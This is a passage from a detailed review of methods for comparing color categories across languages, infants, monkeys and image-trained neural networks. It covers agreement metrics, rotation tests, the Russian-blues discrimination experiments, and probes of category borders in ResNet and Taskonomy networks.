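On normalized mutual information, where 1 means identical groupings, French scored 0.57 against the computed eleven-category division, and the six-term languages averaged 0.53 against the computed six-category one. But 488 of the 1,000 random eleven-category groupings scored higher than French, while only 148 of the random six-category groupings scored higher than the six-term average. French therefore did no better than the random baseline despite its higher raw score, while the six-term languages did clearly better. Jraissati and Douven also calculated five other indices, hoping that all six would give the same result, and the six-category fit was better on every one. They warn that there are no rules of thumb for how high any of these scores should be.

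A distance baseline is hardest to beat when it receives the same information as the model. Imel and Zaslavsky taught language models made-up color words from a few dozen labeled examples, and gave the same examples to a program that assigned each new color the label of the nearest example in RGB space. With 14 words to learn, only one of their four main models beat the program.

### Agreement between people as a ceiling

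The distance between the categories of two groups of people is a more realistic target for a model than perfect agreement, because people do not agree perfectly with one another. However, the choice of groups can change the result.

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, used variation of information to measure how far color-naming systems produced in an experiment were from those of speakers in the World Color Survey. Participants in Berkeley learned made-up color words from a few examples and then used them to name all 330 color chips. Each person's answers supplied the examples for the next person, in chains of 13 people that began with random labels. From the fourth person onwards, the distance was statistically indistinguishable from the average distance between the survey's languages.

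The second ceiling was the agreement among nine English speakers who sorted the chips using *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. The invented systems were as close to the world's languages as those languages are to each other, but they agreed with the nine speakers much less closely than the speakers agreed with one another. A tester who wants to know whether a model will understand English speakers needs this stricter ceiling, based on agreement among speakers of the same language.

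A map of each chip's most common name hides individual quirks, so maps from two large groups of English speakers will be closer together than two individuals' answers are. A model that gives a single answer per chip could therefore look poor beside the agreement between two group maps and still match the group better than most individual speakers do. A fair benchmark for such a model is the typical speaker's distance from a map made from everyone else's answers. This benchmark will be very rough for the survey's smallest samples, such as the six Amarakaeri speakers.

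### Rotating a naming system

A model can beat random shuffles simply by keeping similar colors together. This was a concern for Xu and colleagues because their chains began with scattered labels and became more orderly, which would have brought them closer to any real language. To address this, they rotated each final system along the hue dimension of the chip map, much as Kay and Regier had rotated languages. Rotation doesn't change how orderly a system is, so if orderliness alone explained the fit, the rotated systems would fit just as well.

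The researchers compared three rotations, including a half turn, with the original position, and the match with the survey was significantly worse at each one.

 

The standard chip map has 40 columns of hue, so a system can be rotated to 40 positions while the 10 neutral chips stay in place. The eight-hue example has only eight positions. B fits A equally well in four of them, so its score is no evidence that it shares A's boundaries. C fits A equally well in two, its original position and a half turn away, because A looks the same after a half turn. Eight hues are too few for a convincing rotation test, and even 40 positions are not 40 independent trials, because a shift of one column leaves most chips with the same label.

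Rotation can also test how well a vocabulary suits color space. Jraissati and Douven rotated each vocabulary through every position and calculated W, which measures how well it groups similar colors and separates dissimilar ones. Thirteen of the fifteen six-term languages scored highest unrotated. But ten rotations of the French vocabulary scored higher than the real one, so passing one version of the rotation test does not guarantee passing the other.

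Rotation changes only hue, so if a model sorted colors only into light, medium and dark, its categories would be the same in every position. Rotation therefore could not make its fit worse, however well it matched people.

### How chips, color spaces and metrics change the verdict

All of these scores depend on which colors the test includes. Suppose the eight-hue set had four slightly different shades at position 5 instead of one. B would get all four wrong and match A on only 7 of 11 colors, or 64%, while C would match on 9 of 11, or 82%, so counting matches would now favor C. Including many colors near a boundary lowers the score of a model that misplaces it, and including mostly clear examples hides the error. The standard chips also leave out most dull colors, and *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* (Jraissati and Douven, 2018) points out that little is known about how people categorize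 them.

The choice of color space matters when a method uses distances between colors. Xu and colleagues avoided comparing the centers of categories partly because this relies on CIELAB, whose match to human perception is disputed. Variation of information and NID need only the labels, but the color space used in a model's input can still affect those labels. The language models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested named colors much less like English speakers when the prompt gave CIELAB coordinates instead of RGB.

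The name "normalized mutual information" is ambiguous. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) counts at least six ways of doing the normalization. Dividing by the larger entropy gives C a similarity of 0.67 to A, while dividing by the smaller gives both C and D a perfect 1. A published score means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

The weakness of measures that need only labels is that they treat all errors alike. If a model groups hues 1–4 with 7 and leaves 5, 6 and 8 together, its NID from A is 0.45, the same as B's. But B's error is at the edge of a category, where people often disagree too, whereas this model moves a hue from the middle of one category to the other.

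*Comparing Distributions of Color Words* shows how this weakness can distort research on real languages. The researchers took *cachii*, one of 21 color words recorded in Amuzgo, a language of Mexico, and ranked the others by how similarly they were used. With an ordinary distance between lists of responses, which ignores how similar the chips look, four common words for neighboring colors came 13th, 14th, 19th and 20th. Three words for more distant colors came 15th, 16th and 18th, ahead of two of the neighbors.

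The researchers recommend measures that include perceptual distance, such as earth mover's distance. Earth mover's distance treats each word's pattern of use as a pile of earth spread over the chips, and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. With this measure, the neighboring words rose to 4th, 5th, 12th and 13th, and the distant ones fell to 17th, 18th and 20th. The measure is slow to compute, taking about a week for some 2,300 words, and it again depends on CIELAB.

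Changing the metric also changed a result about the World Color Survey. When Lindsey and Brown sorted speakers' words into more and more groups, some groups split and later merged again. This puzzling pattern disappeared when the researchers built perceptual distances into the data before sorting. The first division, between warm and cool colors, appeared with both methods, so it is a safer standard for a model than the finer groups.

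## Checking whether a boundary lies in perception or only in words

A map of color names shows where speakers switch words, but the colors on either side of the switch may look no more different than any other neighboring colors. Someone who uses the word *tall* for people over 180 centimeters doesn't see a jump in height at that point, and English speakers might likewise see no jump in color between *green* and *blue*. If so, a network that separates colors no better at that boundary than elsewhere would match human perception, even without the boundary found in human naming.

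The usual evidence that a boundary is more than verbal is categorical perception, in which people tell two colors apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary than when they fall on the same side. Early experiments often tested for this advantage with memory tasks or similarity judgments, and words can help with both. Winawer and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that people may remember a color chip partly by its name. People asked which two of three similar chips belong together may also rely on the names, because they have nothing else to decide by.

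Other tasks leave less room for this. In a matching task, people see a color together with two candidates and pick the one that matches it. In visual search, they look for the one square of a different color in a ring of a dozen. Experimenters mostly compare how quickly people respond in these two tasks. In a threshold task, they instead measure the smallest difference that people can detect.

Even a clear speed advantage across a boundary has several possible causes. Years of naming may have sharpened vision at that boundary, or people may silently retrieve the words during the task. The colors may also differ more than the experimenter thought.

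### The Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues tested native speakers of Russian and English on 20 blues running from light to dark. On each trial, a participant saw one square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower two matched it. The wrong square was two or four steps away on the scale. All three squares stayed in view until the participant answered, so the task required little memory. Afterwards, Russian speakers sorted the blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue. The researchers used each person's boundary to classify that person's trials.

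Participants did the task once on its own and twice with something else to remember. In one of these versions they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which occupies the verbal system. In the other they remembered which four squares of a grid were black, which is about as hard but needs no words. The average response times for the closer colors, in milliseconds, were:

| Second task | Russian speakers, across boundary | Russian speakers, within category | English speakers, across boundary | English speakers, within category |
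|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remember a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearse digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling two blues apart when the colors fell on opposite sides of the boundary than when they fell on the same side. They kept this advantage while remembering a grid but lost it while rehearsing digits. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any version, and neither group showed one for colors four steps apart. Yet the English speakers had put the line between light and dark blue in almost the same place as the Russian speakers. Winawer and colleagues conclude that both groups can make the distinction, but that Russian speakers cannot avoid making it.

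Rehearsing digits removed the advantage, which suggests that it depended on words Russian speakers used during the task. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their vision at the boundary, the advantage should have remained. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* notes that using words this way need not be a deliberate strategy, because people may retrieve a name spontaneously without saying it.

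In the version with no second task, Russian speakers were faster across the boundary than within a category, but they were also less accurate (87% correct against 93%), so they might have been trading accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues found that the difference between the language groups remained when they controlled for accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely.

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) raised a more serious problem. The original experiment had only four trials for each pair of colors, so the researchers had to average over pairs that might differ in difficulty. Martinovic and colleagues used 15 of the 20 blues and showed each pair 40 times. They found no advantage at the boundary in 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen, or in 20 in Moscow who saw darker versions of the blues.

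They attribute the earlier result to the difficulty of telling dark blues apart on a light background. Slow responses to the darkest pairs would raise the average for pairs within a category, and such differences in response time tend to be larger in people who respond slowly overall. The Russian speakers in the 2007 experiment were 147 milliseconds slower on average than the English speakers. Darkness could therefore have produced a difference that looked like an effect of vocabulary.

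This explanation does not easily account for the effect of rehearsing digits, which should not make dark blues easier to tell apart. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. Their participants also responded much faster than the original ones, which may have left less time for words to have an effect. In one follow-up analysis, which kept very slow responses and used the same boundary for everyone, they found faster responses at that boundary. The advantage is at best fragile and is poor evidence that Russian speakers see the blues differently.

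Threshold measurements also suggest that categories affect how people judge visible differences more than which differences they can see. Martinovic and colleagues cite work by Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner, who found that people could not detect smaller differences at category boundaries than elsewhere, but that boundaries sometimes affected how quickly people responded to differences they could plainly see.

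### Evidence from other languages

Mongolian has separate words for light and dark blue, *qinker* and *huhe*, while Mandarin has one, *lan*. He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Language and Color Perception*, asked 32 speakers of each language to find the odd square in a ring of 12. Mongolian speakers took 849 milliseconds when the odd square was in a different Mongolian blue category from the others, and 913 when it was in the same one. Mandarin speakers took 852 and 838 milliseconds for the same displays. Neither group showed an advantage for light and dark greens, which both languages cover with one word.

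Both groups saw the same colors, so uneven spacing between the colors alone should have affected them alike. They also responded at similar speeds, so one group being slower overall is unlikely to explain the result. In a further experiment with 40 Mongolian speakers, a verbal memory task disrupted the advantage, but a spatial one did not. This supports the original account of the Russian blues, though it again shows that language affects performance during a task, not that it causes a lasting change in vision.

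The Himba of Namibia speak a language with neighboring categories called *serandu* and *burou*, which cover reds and blues, while English puts purple, lilac and pink between red and blue. In *Categorical Color Perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues tested 43 Himba speakers and 43 English speakers with rings of 12 squares. Himba speakers' searches took 803 milliseconds when the colors crossed the *serandu*–*burou* boundary and 850 when they fell within either category.

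English speakers were also 16 milliseconds faster on pairs that crossed the Himba boundary. Vocabulary doesn't obviously explain this, because every pair crossed some boundary in English. Those pairs may have been slightly easier to tell apart. The 47-millisecond advantage among Himba speakers was still significantly larger. It also remained when Wakui and colleagues compared nine people from each group who responded at similar speeds, though that sample is very small.

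Evidence from brain recordings that language affects perception has weakened. Guillaume Thierry and colleagues reported in 2009 that having two words for blue leads Greek speakers to faster and greater discrimination of light and dark blue, according to the abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*. They relied on an early brain response that researchers took as a sign of processing before attention. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, report that such early differences reflect hue, saturation and lightness contrast, not categories.

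Category effects do not always need active use of words. Wakui and colleagues describe a patient with brain damage, known as LEW, who could barely name or sort colors. When LEW had to choose the odd one out, the choices still followed color categories more than perceptual distance. Color words may help establish categories that later work without them, so even if a category advantage disappears under verbal interference, that does not show that every category effect depends on retrieving a name.

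### Infants and the eye's color channels

Infants who do not yet know color words offer another way to separate perception from vocabulary. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) tested such infants with the color chips of the World Color Survey. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, the researchers repeatedly showed 4- to 6-month-olds one hue and then a new one, with a separate group of infants for each of 13 pairs. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so longer looking at the second hue suggested that they treated it as a different kind of color.

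Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* reports that the infants grouped hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Distances between the hues in CIELAB did not predict which changes the infants noticed, according to a caption from the experiment quoted by Origins of Mind. This counts against the simplest objection, that the infants just responded to larger differences. But CIELAB approximates adults' judgments, so its distances may not match how different two hues look to an infant.

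The best-supported objection concerns the eye's color channels. In early visual processing, one channel compares the signals of long-wavelength and middle-wavelength cones, and another compares the signals of short-wavelength cones with those of both. At certain hues, a channel's signal changes from positive to negative. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, identify these channels as a candidate basis for infants' categories and suggest that adults' color words may form around the breaks the channels create. On this view, most of the infants' distinctions could come from early vision without any concept of red or blue.

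Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The origin of color categories* that infants several months old have already had substantial cultural exposure. All the infants in the 2017 experiment came from a single culture. The experiment shows that infants group colors to some extent before they learn color words, but not that people are born with the categories those words name.

### Four monkeys and an uneven color space

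Garside and colleagues studied macaques, which have nearly the same color vision as people but no language. An earlier experiment had found human-like color categories in macaques, but the colors it used from different categories were also easier to tell apart than colors from the same category. Another had found a boundary between blue and green in people but not in baboons, but it had tested only a narrow range of colors.

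The new experiment used 64 hues of equal lightness and saturation, evenly spaced around a circle in CIELUV, a color space that the CIE designed for the same purpose as CIELAB. A monkey saw a colored disc for three quarters of a second, then a gray screen, then four discs. One of the four matched the first disc, and the monkey earned a reward only for looking at that one. Four macaques completed 209,456 trials, which gave the researchers enough errors to see which colors the animals confused.

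Errors can reveal a category because they should tend toward its center. If monkeys had a category centered on peach, they would tend to mistake colors on either side of peach for colors closer to it. Human errors in a similar task show four such centers, roughly pink, orange, green and blue. A standard analysis of the monkeys' errors, which averages their direction for each color, produced two centers, at peach and teal.

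However, an uneven color space can produce the same averages. Suppose hues P, Q and R are equally spaced in CIELUV, but Q looks more like R than like P. A monkey that has seen Q might choose R by mistake in 20 of 100 trials and P in 5. Its average error leans toward R, even though it has no category there.

The reverse errors can distinguish the two explanations. If the space is uneven, Q and R are hard to tell apart, so a monkey that has seen R should choose Q about 20 times too. If R is the center of a category, the monkey should mistake Q for R much more often than R for Q. The standard analysis doesn't show this difference because it uses only the average error for each color.

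Garside and colleagues therefore fitted several models to the full pattern of confusions. The category model let each color's errors center on a different hue, while the uneven-space model let the true distances between neighboring hues vary. Each had 64 extra parameters, so neither was more flexible. The table gives each model's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

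| Data | No bias | Categories | Uneven space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four monkeys together | 199,416 | 198,616 | 197,402 |
| Monkey CA alone | 97,200 | 96,962 | 95,853 |
| People, from an earlier experiment | 76,577 | 76,191 | 76,912 |

The uneven-space model best fitted the four monkeys' combined data and beat the category model in all 100 random resamplings. The apparent peach and teal categories were therefore probably places where CIELUV puts colors too far apart for how similar they look. For people, the category model did best. The uneven-space model also did better than a model with no bias on a related score with a lighter penalty, and Garside and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms affect human errors.

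One monkey, CA, had an additional bias toward pea green that the others lacked. CA's confusions around pea green were lopsided, as expected if CA had a color category there, although the uneven-space model fitted this animal's data best overall. Garside and colleagues interpret the bias as a private category. If they are right, an animal can form a color category without language, and the experiment could detect one.

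They infer from this that vision alone does not give individuals the same color categories, and that something such as language is needed to bring them into agreement. The evidence against relying on the standard analysis is strong. The evidence for the role of language is weaker, because monkeys and people differ in other ways and the experiment did not vary language. The monkeys also received feedback after every trial, unlike the people in the earlier experiment.

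Another limitation is that the colors all had equal lightness and saturation, so the set contained no good examples of red or yellow. People show only four or five shared categories in this task, fewer than English has names for, so the method misses some. Macaques might share a category for vivid reds that these muted colors could not reveal.

### Boundaries that move with the test colors

In a two-choice task, the range of colors shown can also create a boundary or move one. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, tested this with a game in which players held a blue saber and a green one. About once a second, a cube with a colored stripe flew toward them, and they had to strike it with the saber that better matched the stripe. The boundary was the hue at which a player used both sabers equally often.

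The researchers spaced the hues by measured detection thresholds, so that neighboring blue-green hues were 1.5 just noticeable differences apart. Each block used seven hues. After a baseline block, they moved the whole set one step toward blue or one step toward green, along with the colors of the sabers. They then calculated

shift index = distance between the two boundaries / distance between the centers of the two sets

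A fixed boundary gives 0, and one that shifts as far as the colors do gives 1. The 20 players averaged about 0.5. The centers of the two shifted sets were two steps apart, so the boundaries moved apart by roughly one step. The boundary between pink and purple shifted similarly.

Three more experiments tested possible explanations for the shift. It remained when the researchers balanced the colors so that players used the sabers equally often, and when the sabers kept the same colors throughout and never exactly matched a stripe. In the third experiment, ten players sorted hues that were all green, with no known category boundary among them, and their dividing line also shifted partway.

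Aizenman and colleagues attribute this to a range effect, in which people judge each color partly against the colors they have recently seen. They argue that color categories play only a limited role in fast decisions. But players only had to match colors, not name them, so the experiment does not show that the meaning of *blue* changes within minutes. The result with greens is more important for testers, because it shows that a two-choice task can produce a clear boundary where no category boundary exists.

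Naming boundaries can also shift. When Martinovic and colleagues asked Russian speakers to sort blues on a white background, the boundary between light and dark blue lay at 10.9 on their numbered scale when dark blues were more common and at 12.3 when light blues were. On a gray background, the boundary moved toward darker blues whichever blues were more common, so a pull toward the common colors does not fully explain the shifts. The boundary between *goluboy* (light blue) and the Russian word for green did not shift reliably on either background, which suggests that some naming boundaries shift less easily than others.

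### Applying the same controls to networks

A two-choice test of a network has the same weakness as the saber game. In Akbarinia's grouping test, the probe's answers will usually switch somewhere between the best blue and the best green even if the network has neither category. To check whether the boundary reflects a category, a tester can shift the range of colors, retrain the classifier and see whether the boundary stays in place, as de Vries and colleagues did with a network trained on objects. The tester should also try a range within one human category, such as the greens. If the boundaries there are just as stable as the one between blue and green, stability is not evidence of a human-like category.

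Spacing colors evenly is harder for a network than for people, because human thresholds may not apply to it. A tester can instead measure the smallest difference that a probe can detect around each hue and space the colors by that. The measure used for spacing must differ from the one used to look for categories, because if all neighboring colors are equally far apart in one layer's activity, that layer cannot show a wider gap at a category boundary. Aizenman and colleagues used different measures, spacing colors by detection thresholds and then testing how people matched them. For a network, a tester could space colors by an early layer's activity and look for grouping in a later one.

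Even careful spacing may leave distortions, so a tester should record confusions in both directions, as Garside and colleagues did. A network gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so the tester has to add random noise to produce errors. Garside and colleagues also added flickering noise to their colored discs. If the network mistakes turquoise for blue about as often as blue for turquoise, the two colors are probably just close together in its activity. A strong imbalance toward blue would be better evidence of a category, provided that the readout does not favor blue for every color.

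The language comparisons suggest another control, which is to show the same colors to two networks that differ only in the labels they learned. Tomasello and colleagues did this with their English-like and Russian-like copies of a simulated brain. An uneven color space would affect both copies, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the labels.

Monkey CA's pea green category is a reason to test more than one network. Networks with the same design and training images can still differ because training starts from random weights. A tester who examined only one might mistake a category peculiar to that network for a general result of learning from photographs. Training several copies from different starting weights would show which boundaries recur.

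## Finding color categories inside networks trained only on images

A network that has never learned color words can't name the colors it is shown, so researchers infer its color categories from its activity. De Vries and colleagues repeatedly trained a simple color classifier on a network's activity, shifting the training colors slightly each time, and checked whether the borders between the classifier's categories stayed in place. Akbarinia, a coauthor of that study, tested which human focal color a network treats as most similar to each test color. Both experiments suggest that learning from photographs can produce color categories resembling people's, but their results differ on which training tasks produce these categories and where in the network they appear.

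### Borders that stay in place

The method of shifting the training colors comes from research on pigeons. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colors to three samples, then showed them new colors. The birds switched from one sample to another at similar hues even after training with different samples. De Vries and colleagues adapted this method for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. They replaced the output layer, which scores ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, with a new one and trained it to sort colors, keeping the earlier layers fixed.

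Each training image showed the word "color" on a gray background. The word's hue came from one of several narrow bands, which were spaced evenly around the hue circle and together covered only a fifth of it. The new layer had to identify the band. The researchers then showed the network hues from the whole circle and recorded which band it assigned to each.

Suppose the circle has 100 steps and two neighboring bands lie at hues 10 and 30. If the network has no categories, its answers should switch about halfway between them, at 20. Moving both bands up by 6 should then move the switch to 26. But if the network has a category border at 22, the switch should stay near 22 both times.

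The researchers used 150 positions for the bands and repeated the test with four to nine bands, training 900 new output layers in total. The switches clustered at seven places on the hue circle, including the borders between red and orange, cyan and blue, and blue and purple. English has six basic color terms for the hues on this circle. The network made one more division, separating turquoise from both green and blue.

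Some borders were much more stable than others. The border between cyan and blue hardly moved, while the one between yellow and green moved more. To measure overall stability, the researchers compared pairs of output layers trained on different band positions and calculated how far one layer's predictions had to be shifted around the circle to best match the other's. These shifts are small if the borders are fixed, but vary widely in size if the borders follow the training bands.

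The distribution of slides overlapped by 74% with that of a ResNet-18 trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation whose borders moved in step with the bands. The network's treatment of color is therefore closer to categorical than to continuous, but it is not purely categorical, because the distribution differed significantly from both.

A second ResNet-18 and three deeper versions, with 34, 50 and 101 layers, had most of the same color borders as the first, though occasionally one was missing or extra. de Vries and colleagues also tested five other designs and found a generally similar structure in all but one, VGG-19. They suggest that VGG-19's small filters, which each cover only a few pixels, may make it more sensitive to edges than to colored surfaces.

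### Could the hue circle create the borders?

The test hues run along the edges of the RGB cube, where only one of the three color channels changes at a time. From red to yellow, for example, only green rises, and at yellow it stops rising and red starts to fall. The path has six such corners, which might themselves produce category borders. Lightness also varies along the path, since pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue, so the new output layer could have sorted some colors by lightness.

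To control for lightness, the researchers added ten gray words of random brightness to each image and varied the background's brightness. The borders shifted slightly but kept much the same pattern. To remove the corners, they took hues from a true circle inside the RGB cube. The borders were noisier with the original images, but with the added gray words they matched those from the cube's edges. The corners and lightness therefore don't explain most of the result.

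The experiment tested only fully saturated hues at maximum brightness, a limit that these controls don't remove. It left out browns and pale pinks, so the seven borders apply only to the most vivid colors.

### Learning speed, human observers and colored drawings

If the borders mark real categories, it should be easier to train the network to treat two colors as the same when no border separates them. De Vries and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary search, which improves a set of random guesses by keeping and recombining the best. The search began with 100 guesses, each placing seven borders at random. For each guess, the researchers trained a new output layer to give the same answer to the two narrow bands of color just inside the ends of each proposed category. They stopped training early, so a guess scored well only if the network learned its categories quickly.

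The search kept the ten best guesses, combined borders from the better ones to make 90 new guesses, and repeated this for 40 generations. Over 12 runs, it produced nearly the same borders as the moving bands had, except between green and turquoise. This supports the positions of the borders but not their number, which the researchers fixed at seven. They explained to a reviewer that if the search could also vary the number, it would end up with as few borders as possible, because a single category always gives a perfect score.

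Ten people, including two of the researchers, did a similar task on an iPad. A colored ring appeared with seven colored disks around it, and the person tapped the disk closest in color to the ring. Each person completed 1,225 trials, with ring and disk colors from all around the hue circle. People and the network both had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green one. Some of the people's category borders also moved depending on which disk colors they could choose from.

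The researchers report that the observers' borders lined up with one another far more than expected by chance, but they judged the observers' agreement with the network from the similar positions of the borders and the similar average colors of the categories. A rotation test of the network's borders could quantify that agreement. Because the observers matched colors without naming them, the experiment does not compare the network with the vocabulary of any language.

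Another experiment tested whether the categories matter for recognizing objects. The researchers trained new output layers on 14 kinds of hand-drawn object, such as ducks and strawberries, with each kind filled in hues from its own narrow band. Each of the seven color categories contained two of these bands. They then tested the layers on new drawings in 100 hues. Accuracy generally stayed high across the whole category containing an object's training band and dropped steeply outside it. For example, a layer trained on ducks in only a narrow range of greens would usually recognize ducks in other greens but often not in blues. The layer had to use shape to tell apart the two objects that shared a category.

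One reviewer objected that all these tests retrain the last layer. The tests therefore show that a simple classifier relies on the network's color categories when it learns a new task, but not that the original network used those categories to recognize objects.

### What the photographs and the training task contribute

The borders could come from the colors that are common in photographs. de Vries and colleagues collected the most vivid pixels from 535,497 ImageNet images and used a clustering program to divide their hues into seven groups. Many of the resulting borders fell near the network's, but not exactly on them. The researchers conclude that the distribution of colors in the images probably influences where the borders fall but does not fully determine it.

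They also trained a network on images whose hues they had shifted by a random amount each time, which made color useless for identifying objects. This network's answers no longer followed the order of the hue circle and had no clear borders. An untrained network with random weights gave noisy answers that roughly followed the hue circle, with some tendency for borders to stay in place. A few hints of stable borders are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned color categories.

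The most informative control changed the task but kept the images. A ResNet-18 trained only to tell natural scenes from artificial ones had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hue circle into human-like categories. Since both networks were trained on the same images, the colors in those images alone cannot explain the object-trained network's categories. But the scene network had to learn only two labels, while the object network had to learn 1,000, and telling two labels apart may require much less information about color.

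### Twenty-four tasks and one network design

Akbarinia compared a much wider range of tasks, using networks from *Taskonomy*, a project on how learning one visual task helps with another. For that project, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) assembled 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, with the correct output for every task on every image. They trained one network per task, with tasks ranging from removing noise and finding edges to estimating depth and recognizing objects. All the networks had the same design for the encoder, the part that turns an image into an internal code.

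Akbarinia identified the categories with the odd-one-out test described earlier, counting a probe's choices between pairs of focal colors as votes. Each test color took the label of the focal color with the most votes.

The human standard combined two sets of English color-naming data, from Berlin and Kay in 1969 and from Sturges and Whitfield in 1995, which together label 209 of the 320 colored Munsell chips. The score excluded the other chips, which neither source assigned to one of the eight categories, so the test provides little evidence about colors that are hard to name.

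Akbarinia scored each of the 24 networks by whichever of six layers best matched people. The best network matched people on 82% of the chips and the worst on 16%, not far above the 12.5% expected from picking among eight labels at random. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as recognizing objects, classifying scenes and dividing images into meaningful regions, generally matched people best. Those trained on tasks about three-dimensional shape, such as estimating depth, had moderately human-like categories. Networks trained on tasks that treat the image as a flat pattern, such as removing noise or reproducing the input, did worst. Of the two networks trained to find edges, only the one that found them in three dimensions, rather than in the flat image, had human-like categories.

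The task clearly matters, because the networks had the same design and were trained on the same images. Akbarinia trained five probes per layer but had only one network for each task, so small differences in rank could be due to random starting weights. The gap between 82% and 16% is probably too wide for that explanation.

The score of 16% is surprisingly low. A network that reproduces its input has to preserve color, and assigning each chip to the nearest focal color in RGB matches 68% of the human labels. If the network had kept colors in roughly their RGB arrangement, it should have scored near 68% even without categories. One possible reason for the low score is that the probe found test colors about equally different from every focal color, so tiny irregularities decided the labels. A low score is therefore not enough to tell whether a network represents color continuously, arranges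 it in an unusual way, or is just poorly suited to this probe.

Akbarinia reports that vision-only models such as the ImageNet networks explain over 80% of the human data, but the best vision-only score in this comparison was 76%. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the network with seven borders, scored 68%, no better than the RGB distance baseline. Akbarinia points out that the baseline fell to about a third when only confident answers counted, while the networks' scores hardly changed. But confidence based on distances may not be comparable with confidence based on a probe's choices.

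According to Akbarinia's project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, the baseline's focal colors are the averages of the chips that people gave each name, so some of the baseline's accuracy comes from the same human labels it is scored against. Supplying focal colors also helps the networks, since any system that keeps similar colors together will probably label a test color near focal red as red.

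The two methods gave conflicting results for scene classification. The network that sorted scenes as natural or artificial lacked human-like color categories, while Akbarinia lists scene classification among the tasks that produce them. The Taskonomy network learned to recognize types of scene in indoor images, which may require finer color distinctions than sorting natural from artificial scenes. The readouts also differ, because moving bands can reveal an unfamiliar set of categories, whereas Akbarinia's test assigns every color to one of eight human categories. Applying both readouts to both networks would show whether the networks or the readouts account for the conflicting results.

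### Where in the network do the categories appear?

De Vries and colleagues emphasize the color categories they found at the end of the network, where it represents objects, but Akbarinia found that the match with people's color categories usually peaked in the middle layers and never in the last.

The two experiments took their last readings from different layers. De Vries and colleagues removed the layer that scores the 1,000 objects and read the activity that normally feeds into it. For ImageNet networks, Akbarinia took the last reading from the object scores themselves. A score for "school bus" combines color with shape and other features, so it may be a poor guide to color alone.

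This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because the match in the Taskonomy networks had already declined before the last layer. It also doesn't explain the conflicting results for early layers. When de Vries and colleagues attached new output layers at five depths of ResNet-18, they found similar borders from the shallowest depth onward, although the border between cyan and blue was stronger at later depths. Akbarinia, however, found no category effect in the first layer, and in one example an early layer put bluish parts of a rainbow in the red and brown categories.

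Both findings could be right, because a layer can have stable borders where English has none. The moving bands would detect those borders, but a comparison with English names would give a low score. Gokan and Shapiro may have found an example in the cyan, magenta and yellow categories that appeared in the first layers of most of their 21 networks. They measured how differently each layer responded to pairs of hues around a circle in CIELUV, and attribute these categories to efficient coding of the colors in the images.

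The exceptions were residual networks, such as ResNets, in which shortcuts carry activity past some layers. Their first layers had systematically different categories. Early categories therefore need not match human ones, but this result does not identify the early categories in the ResNets that de Vries and colleagues tested.

Igali and Shamoi also examined each layer, comparing networks with a graded model of color naming, in which a color can belong partly to several categories. In most networks, the match was already high in early layers and declined toward the output, which does not exactly fit either account above. They trained no probe and used the average activity across the image, so some of the disagreement about layers may come from how each study measured them.

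### Graded similarity and single labels

Akbarinia argues that networks whose categories differ may still represent color similarly. The probe's choices for each chip form a table of how often each of the eight focal colors beat each of the others, which is then reduced to a single label. Suppose one network groups a turquoise chip with green in 52% of trials and with blue in 48%, and another does the reverse. Their tables are almost identical, but the first network labels the chip green and the second labels it blue.

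Across all the layers of the ImageNet and CLIP networks, the tables had an average correlation of 0.63, while the labels matched for 54% of chips. Akbarinia concludes that the graded representations are considerably more similar than the categories. But a correlation of 0.63 does not mean 63% agreement. Unrelated tables would have a correlation near 0, while unrelated labels would still match on about 12.5% of chips if all eight were equally common. Correcting the 54% for chance gives

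(0.54 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.47

This still isn't comparable with a correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A fairer comparison would express each measure relative to its own floor and ceiling. Shuffling the chips in one network could give the floor, and comparing two probes trained on the same layer could give the ceiling.

Among the Taskonomy networks, the graded tables had a correlation of about 0.65 for most tasks. The networks trained on flat-image tasks were an exception, and they were also the furthest from human categories. Turning graded choices into single labels therefore cannot fully explain their poor match.

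Graded measures also make the ImageNet networks look less human-like. Akbarinia compared the tables with data on how consistently British and German adults name colors. The two groups of people correlated at 0.67 with each other, while the ImageNet networks correlated at only 0.35 with people.

### Networks that learn without labels

Igali and Shamoi's networks had similar categories but differed clearly on graded measures, which is nearly the opposite of Akbarinia's pattern. They compared the networks with a model of human color perception that has 86 overlapping categories and was fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. To score categories, they clustered the chips by the network's activity and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the human model's main category for each chip. To score graded structure, they checked whether pairs of chips that were more different in the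 network were also more different in the human model.

Two color systems can agree on this graded measure just because both follow ordinary color distance. Igali and Shamoi therefore used a partial correlation, which removes what each shares with color distance:

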